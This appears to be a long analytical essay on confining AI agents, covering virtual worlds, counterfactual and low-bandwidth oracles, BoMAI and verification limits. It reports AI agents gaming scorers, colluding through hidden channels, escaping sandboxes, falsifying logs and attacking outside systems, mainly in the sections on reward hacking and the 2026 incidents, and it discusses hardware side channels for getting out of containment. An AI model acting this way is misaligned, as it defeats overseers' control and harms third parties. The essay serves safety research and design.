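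A designer could also produce much the same behaviour as indifference by changing the agent's beliefs. Before X, an agent that maximises v chooses as if it were maximising u and were certain that X would come out 0. In *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong notes that indifference is often equivalent to having incorrect beliefs, but less fragile. An agent with the false belief might work out that its host can fail, and perhaps that someone had tampered with its beliefs. It would then have a reason to protect the host, because it still prefers a run without a break. An indifferent agent can know the true probability because it loses nothing from a break. Armstrong's 2016 agent has a similar weakness if its safety depends on never considering that it can cause bit flips itself. Compensation of the right size would make that false belief less important, because an agent that discovered the truth would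 still gain nothing by breaking its machine.

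## Limiting the run when the agent cannot be fully specified

Armstrong's original design needs a complete specification of the agent, and nobody has written one for a capable planner. Several other designs leave the agent's reasoning unspecified and restrict when and where it can receive reward, so that influence over the outside world would come too late to increase its reward. These agents would still plan better with more memory or computing steps, because their definition of success, unlike Q's, doesn't refer to fixed limits. The builder therefore has to rely on physical barriers to keep them from getting extra hardware.

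### Confinement until time T

In June 2016, Armstrong proposed a simpler version of his idea. The operators physically confine the AI until a time T, and its utility depends only on events before T. They switch it off at T and read its output only afterward. The agent therefore gains no utility from writing a message that would persuade its readers, because nobody reads it until after T. If the designer uses a clock to define T, the clock must also be out of the agent's reach, since stopping it would give the agent more time to earn utility.

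The operators can't safely watch this agent, although Armstrong wanted them to watch the original one. This agent's goal concerns physical events, which a spectator can still change before T, rather than only an abstract computation. If its notes appeared on a screen, it might try to bribe an operator to raise its score, as Hibbard feared his simulated agent would.

The design also requires the agent to give no weight to events after T. Suppose a mistake gives them one millionth of the total weight. If two outputs solve the task equally well, but one contains a passage that would persuade its readers to act for the agent, that small weight is enough to make the agent choose the output with the passage. Armstrong saw this as the main weakness of the idea, which works only if its assumptions are exactly right.

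His remedies either leave the agent less room for manipulation or make manipulation reduce its reward. The operators could allow only a short output, or erase the record of the run, though they would normally want to study it. The designer could also try to write a reward function under which the agent can't work out a manipulation without losing some of its ordinary reward. If the task and the future are each worth at most 1 before weighting, a loss of two millionths would make the agent leave the passage out.

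### Answers chosen as if nobody will read them

Armstrong also considered adding a chance event E that would erase the output before anyone sees it. The designer multiplies the agent's utility by I_E, which is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. Every world in which people read the output then has zero utility for the agent, whatever the output does to them.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) develops this into a design for an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would always give such an answer. If the operators ended every episode before reading the answer and gave no reward, the oracle would have no reason to seek release, but it would have no reason to be helpful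 either.

The counterfactual oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. With some small probability, an event E happens and hides the answer. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and pays a reward R. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets nothing, the operators shut it down, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is therefore I_E·R, where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle has to choose its answer before it knows whether E will happen, so it gives the answer that would score best if nobody read it, and people usually get to read that answer.

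An oracle that could influence E would make E happen, because it gets no reward otherwise. Utility indifference avoids this preference by compensating the agent, but here the designer has to ensure that the oracle can't influence the random process.

The reward also has to make honesty the best policy. Suppose the question asks for a number F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle answers o. A proper scoring rule is a payment whose average is highest when o is the expected value of F. For any smooth function g whose graph curves upwards, one such rule is

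S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)·g′(o)

where g′ is the slope of g. This is the height at F of the straight line that touches the graph of g at o. The average payment is the height of that line at the expected value of F. The line lies below the graph except where the two touch, so the oracle does best by making them touch at the expected value. With g(o) = o², the rule amounts to a penalty of (F − o)², apart from a term the oracle can't influence. Because the oracle earns a reward only if E happens, it reports the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

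Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in this way. In erased episodes, company i earned 26 − i. When people read the prediction, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction, because investors and customers reacted to it. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the ones where people read the prediction. Even with a perfect counterfactual oracle, actual profits would be 30% above the published predictions, a mean squared error of about 19.

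An oracle that learned from published predictions would settle on 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that prediction makes it come true: 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle would be accurate, but partly because of its own influence. The experiment illustrates this difference well, but it doesn't test safety, since a network this small can't manipulate anyone.

The design limits which questions people can ask. An oracle that predicts whether a medical treatment will work gives useful answers only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the automatic system learns the result. The operators also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Unrelated groups could cause the same problem by running their own oracles, unless all of them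 erased their answers on the same occasions.

Erasure that occasionally fails does limited damage if the answer is a number. Under the squared penalty, moving the answer a distance d from the honest one reduces the oracle's reward by d² on average. If there is a one in a million chance that somebody reads an erased answer, and manipulating this reader would bring 100 units of reward, the manipulation adds at most 0.0001 to the oracle's expected reward. The oracle therefore won't move its answer by more than about 0.01. Armstrong similarly expected in 2016 that manipulation would affect only the least significant figures. But if the oracle can tamper with the automatic scoring system, it has a reason to do so in every erased episode, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it can't.

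*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) answers a question from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about whether the oracle needs a utility function. It concludes that a sequence predictor, which only predicts what comes next, can be counterfactual in the same way. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* connects this to ordinary machine learning, where an erasure means that the current episode becomes a training example. The post quotes an argument that if the learner can't predict which episodes will be used for training, there can be no noticeable difference between training and use, so good behaviour in one implies good behaviour in the other. This is reassuring about average performance, but with an erasure rate of 1%, the learner's first harmful answer has a 99% chance of reaching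 a reader before training can correct it.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can know that people will read its answer. It chooses from a list of answers, which its designers have checked for any that could lead to its release. The list may contain only "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one the designers think could be dangerous.

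Suppose an oracle is asked which company on a list L will have the best-performing shares next week. If r(o) is the final rank of the chosen company, the reward can be (|L| − r(o))/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the length of the list. The oracle then gets 1 for naming the best company and 0 for naming the worst. Because people act on the answer before the oracle gets its reward, the oracle may score higher by naming a company whose share price will rise once investors hear the name. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing.

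In return, people can ask questions whose answers no automatic system could score. To learn which of several research projects is most promising, they could fund the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice did. That judgement can be entirely subjective, as long as the oracle can predict it.

Each answer must be a separate task with its own reward. An oracle that cared about later rewards could spread a dangerous message over several individually harmless answers, and two oracles could do the same. Suppose a five-bit answer is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. The operators could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, but if they can check only the complete answer,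 each oracle can contribute half of a message that leads to the release of both.

This oracle has a goal about the real world and depends on its designers having found every dangerous entry in the list. Finding them all seems feasible for "yes" and "no", at least with regard to release, though an incorrect "yes" to some questions could still do harm. It becomes much harder as the permitted messages get longer.

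### Boxed Myopic AI

Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) applies the time limit to a long series of episodes and comes with formal theorems. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter introduced it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI shows the operator a short text, and the operator replies with a text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for all remaining steps. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received every reward it is trying to maximise. Unlike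 the operators of Armstrong's time-limited AI, BoMAI's operator can read what it writes during the episode, because the operator is locked in too.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes and types by blocking laser beams. Near-vacuums separate the layers, and a metal cage blocks radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They think the hardest leak to prevent is sound travelling through the solid supports, and they leave part of that engineering problem open.

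BoMAI is a variant of AIXI. It begins with a prior, which gives each of its possible world-models a probability, and updates these probabilities as it learns. At the start of an episode it selects the most probable model and follows the best plan according to that model. In some episodes a human mentor, who isn't the operator, chooses the actions instead. The probability of this is

p = min(1, η·IG)

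where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain about the world and the mentor's behaviour, and η is a positive constant. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), Cohen explained why a person does the exploring. An agent with insatiable curiosity would have to try killing everyone, just to check that this wasn't a strange way to score.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of p² over all episodes has a finite expected value, where p is the probability that the mentor takes over an episode. The sum is finite because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and therefore has a finite amount to learn. If p stayed at 1% forever, each episode would add 0.0001 and the sum would grow without limit, so p has to shrink. They also prove that BoMAI's predictions approach the truth, whether it or the mentor is acting, and that in the long run its expected reward is at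 least as high as the mentor's. They expect it to be vastly higher, because people don't learn everything their observations could teach them, but this is speculation.

These results require the true world and the mentor's true policy to be among the possibilities BoMAI considers. The set of possibilities must therefore be huge, and BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could run it. Cohen and colleagues hope that practical designs can use its safety features.

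### The prior that penalises memory

A sealed room isn't enough to make BoMAI safe, because BoMAI plans with a learned model of the room, and that model may be wrong. The computer stores each reward in memory, and something could alter that memory later. One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator enters, and another as the number the memory cell eventually holds. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the cell, so BoMAI can't tell them apart from experience. If it used the second model, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that rewrites the cell. This is the same ambiguity as in "win this game", but in the agent's learned model. Holtman's counterfactual planner avoids it because the designer chooses the planning model.

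Cohen and colleagues use the prior to favour the first model. Each world-model is a Turing machine with two work tapes, one with ℓ cells and one without limit. During an episode the machine can use only the limited tape. Between episodes it can use the unlimited tape but can't produce any observations or rewards. A model in which the outside world changes during an episode has to keep track of those changes on the limited tape. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can work out the changes later, on the unlimited tape. A model's prior probability is proportional to

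β^Space / (S²·N_S), where Space = ℓ + log₂ S

Here S is the number of the machine's internal states, N_S is the number of machines with that many states, and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a tampering model that needs 20 more cells than the honest one and has the same number of states is about a million times less probable. Experience doesn't favour either model, so the ratio never changes.

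Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the episode's actions cause. Their safety theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. In the long run, the model BoMAI selects is accurate, and a small enough β makes it very likely that this model needs no more space than the true one. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more space than the true one, so BoMAI eventually stops selecting such models.

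The assumption is plausible, since modelling a room and its surroundings should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But the evidence is thin, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. They looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that performed above the median and used the width of its widest layer as a stand-in for memory. Larger tasks tended to need wider networks. The width was 20 for a task with 2 state variables, 8 for one with 3, and 400 and 1,600 for two with 24. But the tasks differ in much more than size, and none contains another as the world contains a room.

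The assumption also depends on the walls blocking outside influence during an episode. If outside events could affect the operator's rewards in that time, the true model would not be benign, and BoMAI would learn about the leak as it learned that model.

A small β also has a drawback, because it penalises the true model relative to cruder ones. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude rival but gives each observation twice the probability. If β^Space is the only other factor, BoMAI needs about 1,000 observations to prefer the true model when β is 0.5, and about 3,300 when β is 0.1.

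The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes must pass before BoMAI is safe. This omission mattered in the first version of the design, whose prior penalised slow world-models instead of large ones. Christiano pointed out in a forum discussion that a model could avoid the penalty by storing ready-made predictions for the early episodes. He estimated that the penalty would have no effect until after more episodes than anyone could ever run. The theorem was still true, but Cohen agreed with the criticism, and the team later replaced the prior. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that even a young BoMAI would be safe, because it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and would do so long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside. That seems likely, but it isn't part of the proof.

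Even a BoMAI with a benign model can manipulate the person in the room. Wei Dai, a commenter who won one of Cohen's prizes for criticism, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would answer "no" even if the truth were "yes", because its rewards end when the operator leaves. Dai also worried that it might win high rewards by giving the operator a persuasive but harmful set of ideas, which the operator would then spread. Cohen thought such a disaster was unlikely by accident, since BoMAI gains nothing from what the operator does later. This is a fair reply about probability, but the operator can still carry harmful ideas out of the room.

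### What each design depends on

The designs differ in how much a designer has to define and how much the physical surroundings have to guarantee.

| Design | What the designer must specify exactly | What must be physically true | What people can use it for | What one small error does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual agent | The world, the goal, and the agent's code and limits | The host runs the program accurately, or the agent can still detect a break | Anything they can learn by watching the virtual world | A goal about the physical run gives the agent a reason to control the host |
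| Time-limited AI | A utility function that ignores everything after T | The barriers hold, and nobody reads anything before T | An output they read after T | Any weight on later events makes costless manipulation worthwhile |
| Counterfactual oracle | The question and the scoring rule | Erased answers stay hidden, and the oracle can't influence E or the scoring | Predictions that an automatic system can check | A rare leak shifts a numerical answer slightly, but a weakness in the scoring system invites tampering |
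| Low-bandwidth oracle | The list of answers and a separate reward for each question | The oracle has no other way to act | Choices from a short list, including matters of judgement | One dangerous entry in the list may be the answer the oracle prefers |
| BoMAI | The learning rule, the prior and the end of each episode | The closed room leaks no information, and the computer stays intact | Tasks that an operator can reward without leaving | A leak can make influence over the outside world pay within the episode |

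A builder can combine some of these protections. For example, a counterfactual oracle that answers from a short list has reason to pick a dangerous entry only if it also expects somebody to read an erased answer. Adding Armstrong's time limit to a virtual agent would have a bigger drawback, because the operators would have to stop watching the virtual world while the agent worked in it.

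## Building it: faulty code and goals that training does not fix

A design that works on paper can fail in two ways when someone builds it. The program may not match its specification, or the agent may pursue a goal other than the one its designer wrote. Programmers can prove a good deal about whether a program matches its specification, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee what goal a trained agent will have.

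### What a proof about a program covers

Testing tries a program on some of its possible inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets its specification on all of them. A second program usually checks each step of the proof. A builder could prove that the agent in the lock world stops within 10,000 steps, stays inside its memory and always outputs either ∅ or one of the 256 strings. The builder could also prove that Q returns the first string that opens the lock among its first 200 tests.

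In 2009, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code of the seL4 kernel matches its specification. A kernel is the core of an operating system and divides memory and processor time among programs. A verified kernel would be a good base for a host, because it can keep the virtual world's memory separate from everything else on the machine. But the proof assumed that the hardware works as its manual describes and that the compiler correctly translates the code into processor instructions. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler but not the one about the hardware.

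Hardware doesn't always behave as its manual describes. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) discuss how to build a container for testing an AGI with unknown abilities and motives. One of their examples is RowHammer, a weakness in memory chips. By repeatedly reading some memory cells, a program can change nearby cells that it has no permission to touch. Researchers have triggered this from JavaScript, which gives programs no direct access to memory. A proof about the code wouldn't predict the change, because the code never writes to those cells. Babcock and colleagues also noted that people were still finding security holes in the sandboxes and virtual machines that isolate programs. They recommended several layers of protection with alarms, so that developers could shut the AGI down before it got through the next layer.

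Most proofs concern the values a program calculates, not how long it takes or what signals its circuits emit. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* cite research in which access to a clock revealed another program's secrets, and research in which a program transmitted data by using memory in a pattern that caused radio interference. An agent whose only clock counts virtual ticks can't observe delays on the host, provided the world's rules prevent chance variations in the hardware from affecting what happens there. But people near the machine could still measure delays and radio signals, so information could get out.

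Verification also can't detect a mistake in the specification. If the designer accidentally gives utility 1 to strings that fail and 0 to the string that works, a proof will confirm that the agent avoids opening locks. The rules of a virtual world can likewise differ from what the designer intended.

### Emulator bugs and an agent that has no use for them

Babcock and colleagues imagine an AGI trained to get a high score in Super Mario Brothers. To this agent, a bug in the game is as much a part of the world as electricity is to people. Human players have used such bugs to skip levels and to run their own code, which can set the score to 2^31 − 1, the largest number the game can store. The AGI might discover that the software that passes it the score can hold a larger number. It might then look for bugs in the emulator, the program that imitates the game console, and use them to run code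 on the host computer. It would then have left two restricted environments, each time for a vastly higher score. It might go on to find the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

This is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the AGI's goal is the score it receives. The lock world shows how a similar bug would affect an agent with a goal about the rules. Suppose the host stores the agent's string in eight memory cells and the target in the next eight. The rules allow only eight-bit strings, but the programmer forgot to check the length. If h also produces eight-bit values, the agent can take any string s, calculate h(s), and submit s followed by h(s) as one sixteen-bit string. The second half overwrites the target, and the lock opens. An agent whose goal is a high score would use this trick to open every lock, instead of 79% of them.

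An agent whose goal concerns the rules gains nothing from the trick, because under those rules a sixteen-bit string doesn't open any lock. This is an advantage for a builder who can't be sure they have removed every bug.

A bug can still mislead an agent that has the right goal. A planner might run the host's faulty copy of the lock world to work out what the rules imply. The sixteen-bit string would work in that copy, so the planner would submit it, wrongly believing that the rules allow it. To avoid this, the planner has to calculate from the specification instead of the faulty code.

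The designer might instead define the virtual world as whatever the code does. The sixteen-bit string is then a legitimate solution, though the operators learn nothing useful from it. If the code is in C, even this definition fails, because the C standard doesn't specify what happens when a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The agent's goal then refers to a world whose rules are incomplete.

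Bugs in the agent's own code are more serious. If a programmer reverses a comparison in the utility function, or omits the check that restricts Q to what it can find in 10,000 steps, the agent may lose the property that made other bugs harmless. The code that defines the goal and the limits therefore most needs to be verified. In a hand-written agent this code may be fairly short, even if the virtual world is large.

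### Limits in code and goals from training

A builder can enforce resource limits without knowing the agent's goal. The program that runs the agent can stop it after 10,000 steps, give it a fixed block of memory, and discard any output that isn't on the list of actions. These limits apply equally to a hand-written planner, a neural network and a random-number generator. The builder can verify the limits once and then run any agent under them.

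The goal of a neural network is harder to control. A network is a large set of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, with no written utility function that someone could check. Reward training changes these numbers to make rewarded actions more likely, based only on what the network did and how much reward it got. As long as tampering is impossible, the network earns the same reward whether its goal concerns the rules, the host's memory or the score signal, so training in a simulator doesn't select the goal the designer wanted.

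If tampering is possible during training, the reward may favour the wrong goal. Suppose the network can tamper with its score in the lock world. An undetected attempt earns 1, and a detected one earns 0, the same as an honest failure. After 200 failed tests, an honest guess among the remaining 56 strings has a 1/56 chance of success, so tampering earns more on average unless the operators catch over about 98% of attempts. They could also reward the network for reporting that it has failed. If they catch 90% of attempts, a reward above 0.1 makes an honest report worth more than tampering. But the network would still be learning from a score, and might learn to satisfy whatever system checks the reports.

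### How often agents tamper with their tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Several recent studies measure how often AI agents do it, mostly in programming and data analysis.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. An agent could write the expected test answers into its program or edit the test files. The researchers observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They also saw what they call misaligned behaviour in both of these and in Google's Gemini CLI.

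*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports on seven leading agents that had to build predictive models from artificial tables of data. The tasks contained three kinds of planted shortcut that raised the score without solving the problem. Judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Adding instructions about valid methods reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. The paper calls its result a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when they are available. That seems too strong, since agents might behave better with other kinds of shortcut or in real tasks.

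*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests 13 models from four companies on multi-step tasks. The agents could cheat by skipping a check, inferring an answer from information around the task, or tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. In a comparison that included DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, the rate of reward hacking was 13.9% with such training and 0.6% without it. Making the environment harder to exploit cut the overall rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without reducing task success. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

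Only some of these shortcuts are like the sixteen-bit string, because an agent that edits the tests interferes with the scoring system but one that skips a check doesn't. The results still suggest that training an agent on a score doesn't reliably make it pursue the task the score is meant to measure. They also give some support to limits in code, because hardening the environment worked well in one study while instructions achieved little in another, though the studies used different tasks.

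### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Many got around these controls, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

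The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and records of the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model.

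The agents seemed to be trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as specified. They had found other ways to produce the secret strings, but believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. Groups of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive or alter the scorer, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had also falsified small parts of those records, apparently as tests.

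METR used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. The model classified 97 as wanting the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. METR's staff didn't have time to check these classifications closely. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

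OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. METR found that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In either case the agents were trying to score well, and neither account suggests that they wanted escape for its own sake. They had also misjudged the scorer, and their effort gained them nothing because OpenAI's version never checked which method an agent had used.

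OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the July tests. Task difficulty also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In later tests, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Instructions may therefore matter more than *BAITBENCH* suggests, although OpenAI's figure also includes the effect of the software.

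OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with updates to September, explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October report in Fortune, covers an analysis of the test's scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two coauthors. An agent got the same failing score whether it admitted failure or OpenAI caught it cheating, as in the lock world example above. Knox thought this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of training that rewards models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely.

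Financiarul also describes an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeatedly rewarded a model for taking known shortcuts. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. The experiment is more direct evidence than the July incident that habits learned in one simulated task can carry over to others.

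On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but had made only 27 public. It also alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these claims, and the 80 occasions were not necessarily all successful attacks.

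### Real systems that looked like part of a simulation

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six runs. The models were looking for a secret string in a fictional scenario. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

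The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued, in two cases because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, and its actions affected 15 outside systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' goals. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

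A false belief that everything is simulated made these models more dangerous, because they saw no harm in attacking what they found. The same could happen to an agent told to care only about "the simulation". If the agent takes this to mean whatever its actions can affect, a faulty connection to real systems can make it count those systems as part of the simulation. Armstrong's agent avoids this problem if explicit rules define its world, and a fixed list of actions gives further protection. In the lock world, for example, an open internet connection does no harm if the host accepts only eight-bit strings and never passes them to the network.

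### How far the incidents count against the proposal

None of these agents followed Armstrong's design: nobody had written them a utility function about an abstract world, and they could run general commands on computers with a path to the internet. So their behaviour doesn't refute the argument that an agent with the right goal would leave its host alone. But it weakens the hope that a builder could get such an agent by training a network on tasks in a sandbox and rewarding it for success.

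The OpenAI incident also shows that limits on each agent don't limit a group. According to OpenAI, the message channel let agents pool the computing power of separate runs. Two copies of the lock-world agent that face the same lock could do this by testing 128 strings each. Each copy would use 6,400 steps, which is within its limit, but together they could open any lock. Babcock and colleagues had already required a container to prevent simultaneous tests from exchanging information. In Armstrong's design, a message from another copy would be a break, because the rules of the virtual world include no other copy.

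Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR found that they often said they were doing this to help their peers. Armstrong wanted his agent to have no preferences about other runs, and the reward-limited designs also assume that an agent seeks only its own reward. OpenAI's agents didn't reliably behave this way, even though OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. A builder who wants agents to be indifferent to other runs should probably avoid such training.

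### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should begin with weak versions of an agent because, as Babcock and colleagues point out, a test of whether an AGI is safe to test may itself be unsafe. Some of the following checks concern the program, and others concern the agent's goal.

1. Trace everything that the utility function depends on. If it uses a score, a sensor reading or a stored record that can change during the run, the goal concerns the physical run. This check works only if someone has written the utility function down, so it isn't available for a trained network.

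2. Send the virtual world every permitted action, along with strings that are too long, too short or malformed. In the lock world, this would reveal the bug with the sixteen-bit string. In a larger world nobody can try every input, so the reviewer would need a proof that the host rejects anything not on the list.

3. Run the same agent from the same starting state on two different kinds of computer, with separately written versions of the virtual machine, and compare their memory after every step. Any difference reveals a hardware fault, a programming error or a gap in the rules. A mistake that both versions share would go unnoticed.

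4. Double the step limit of the running program without changing the specification stored inside it. Q should return the same answer for all 256 locks. If it opens more than 200, its test for success doesn't really include the original limit. An ordinary search program would also open more locks, so a bad result shows that extra steps are useful to the agent but not that it would try to get them.

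5. Count successes on locks with random combinations. No agent that stays within its limits can open more than about 785 out of 1,000 on average, and chance alone would usually move the result by only about 13. If the agent opens 850, it is probably getting extra computing power, receiving information about the combinations, or tampering with the result. Few realistic tasks have a known maximum like this, which is a good reason to include some that do.

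6. Give the agent a lock that no string can open. Q will test 200 strings and return ∅. If a trained agent starts examining the scoring system instead, it may behave as OpenAI's agents did on impossible tasks.

7. Plant a way to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), some tasks let the agent edit the scorer in its own workspace, while a separate evaluator in an isolated container recalculates the result from data the agent can't see. A high score from the first and a low one from the second would suggest cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) provides 89 programming environments with planted shortcuts that trigger automatic detection. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to the detection of cheating, but that a language model judging the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases. A reviewer should therefore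 read the record of the run as well as compare scores.

8. Make the score disagree with the rules. The operators could show the agent records in which string 7 always earns full marks, even on locks it doesn't open, and then give it a new lock without any further training. If it submits string 7 after finding the right combination, its goal is probably the score. If it submits the right combination, its goal may be about the rules, but it may also have recognised the test and chosen the answer that the reviewer wanted to see.

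## Getting useful results out of a confined agent

A confined agent that works as intended acts only in a virtual world, so it does not cure real patients. People have to work out what it did from the record of that world, decide whether the same thing would work in the real world, and carry it out themselves. An agent with nothing to gain from harming anyone can still produce a harmful plan, so these steps need as much care as the confinement.

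### Run, find the loophole, run again

Armstrong's procedure for the abstract room starts with a rough definition of "alive and not having cancer". In *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* he expected the AI's first solution to kill the patient by exploiting a gap in that definition. For example, if "alive" means only that oxygenated blood circulates, the agent could poison both the tumour and the brain and keep the blood moving with a pump. The operators would study the record, add a requirement about brain function, perhaps put more tools in the room, and run the agent again. Armstrong thought a few rounds would probably produce a cure that met their approximate requirements.

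The operators then study how the cure works. They can give the simulated patient a different cancer and compare the agent's methods, or require a single method to work in every case. This exposes cures that depend on a peculiarity of one patient. If one patient in ten shares the peculiarity, such a cure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working on all five patients chosen at random.

Armstrong liked the procedure because it relies on people understanding mistakes afterwards and adapting, which they do well. A failed run affects nobody outside, and the operators can restore the room exactly, change one thing and try again.

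Operators who keep changing the simulated room until they like the result are selecting for their own approval, which Armstrong warned is unsafe to optimise. Suppose 1 in 100 of the agent's methods is a genuine cure, and 1 in 1,000 looks like a cure but has a harmful flaw that the reviewers can't see. If they reject everything else, the method they approve is genuine about 91% of the time. If only 1 in 10,000 methods is a genuine cure and the rate of harmful ones stays the same, the approved method is harmful about 91% of the time, even though the agent never tried to deceive anyone. More reruns don't improve these odds, but better reviewing does if it finds flaws the reviewers used to miss.

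Armstrong gave the same warning about large-scale search and about evolving the AI to win approval. Evolution seems the worse of the two, because keeping whichever versions of the agent give the most appealing answers changes the agent itself and not just its task, as tightening a definition does. After many rounds, the agent might have a goal involving the approval of people outside the room.

Armstrong warned against releasing an AI just because it behaved well in its virtual world. This warning applies even to a planner that cares only about the room. If someone connected the planner to a real surgical robot, it would ignore anything missing from its model, such as a nurse's hand in the robot's path. Armstrong preferred to use virtual worlds to collect examples of how AIs misbehave, which might help people control AIs elsewhere.

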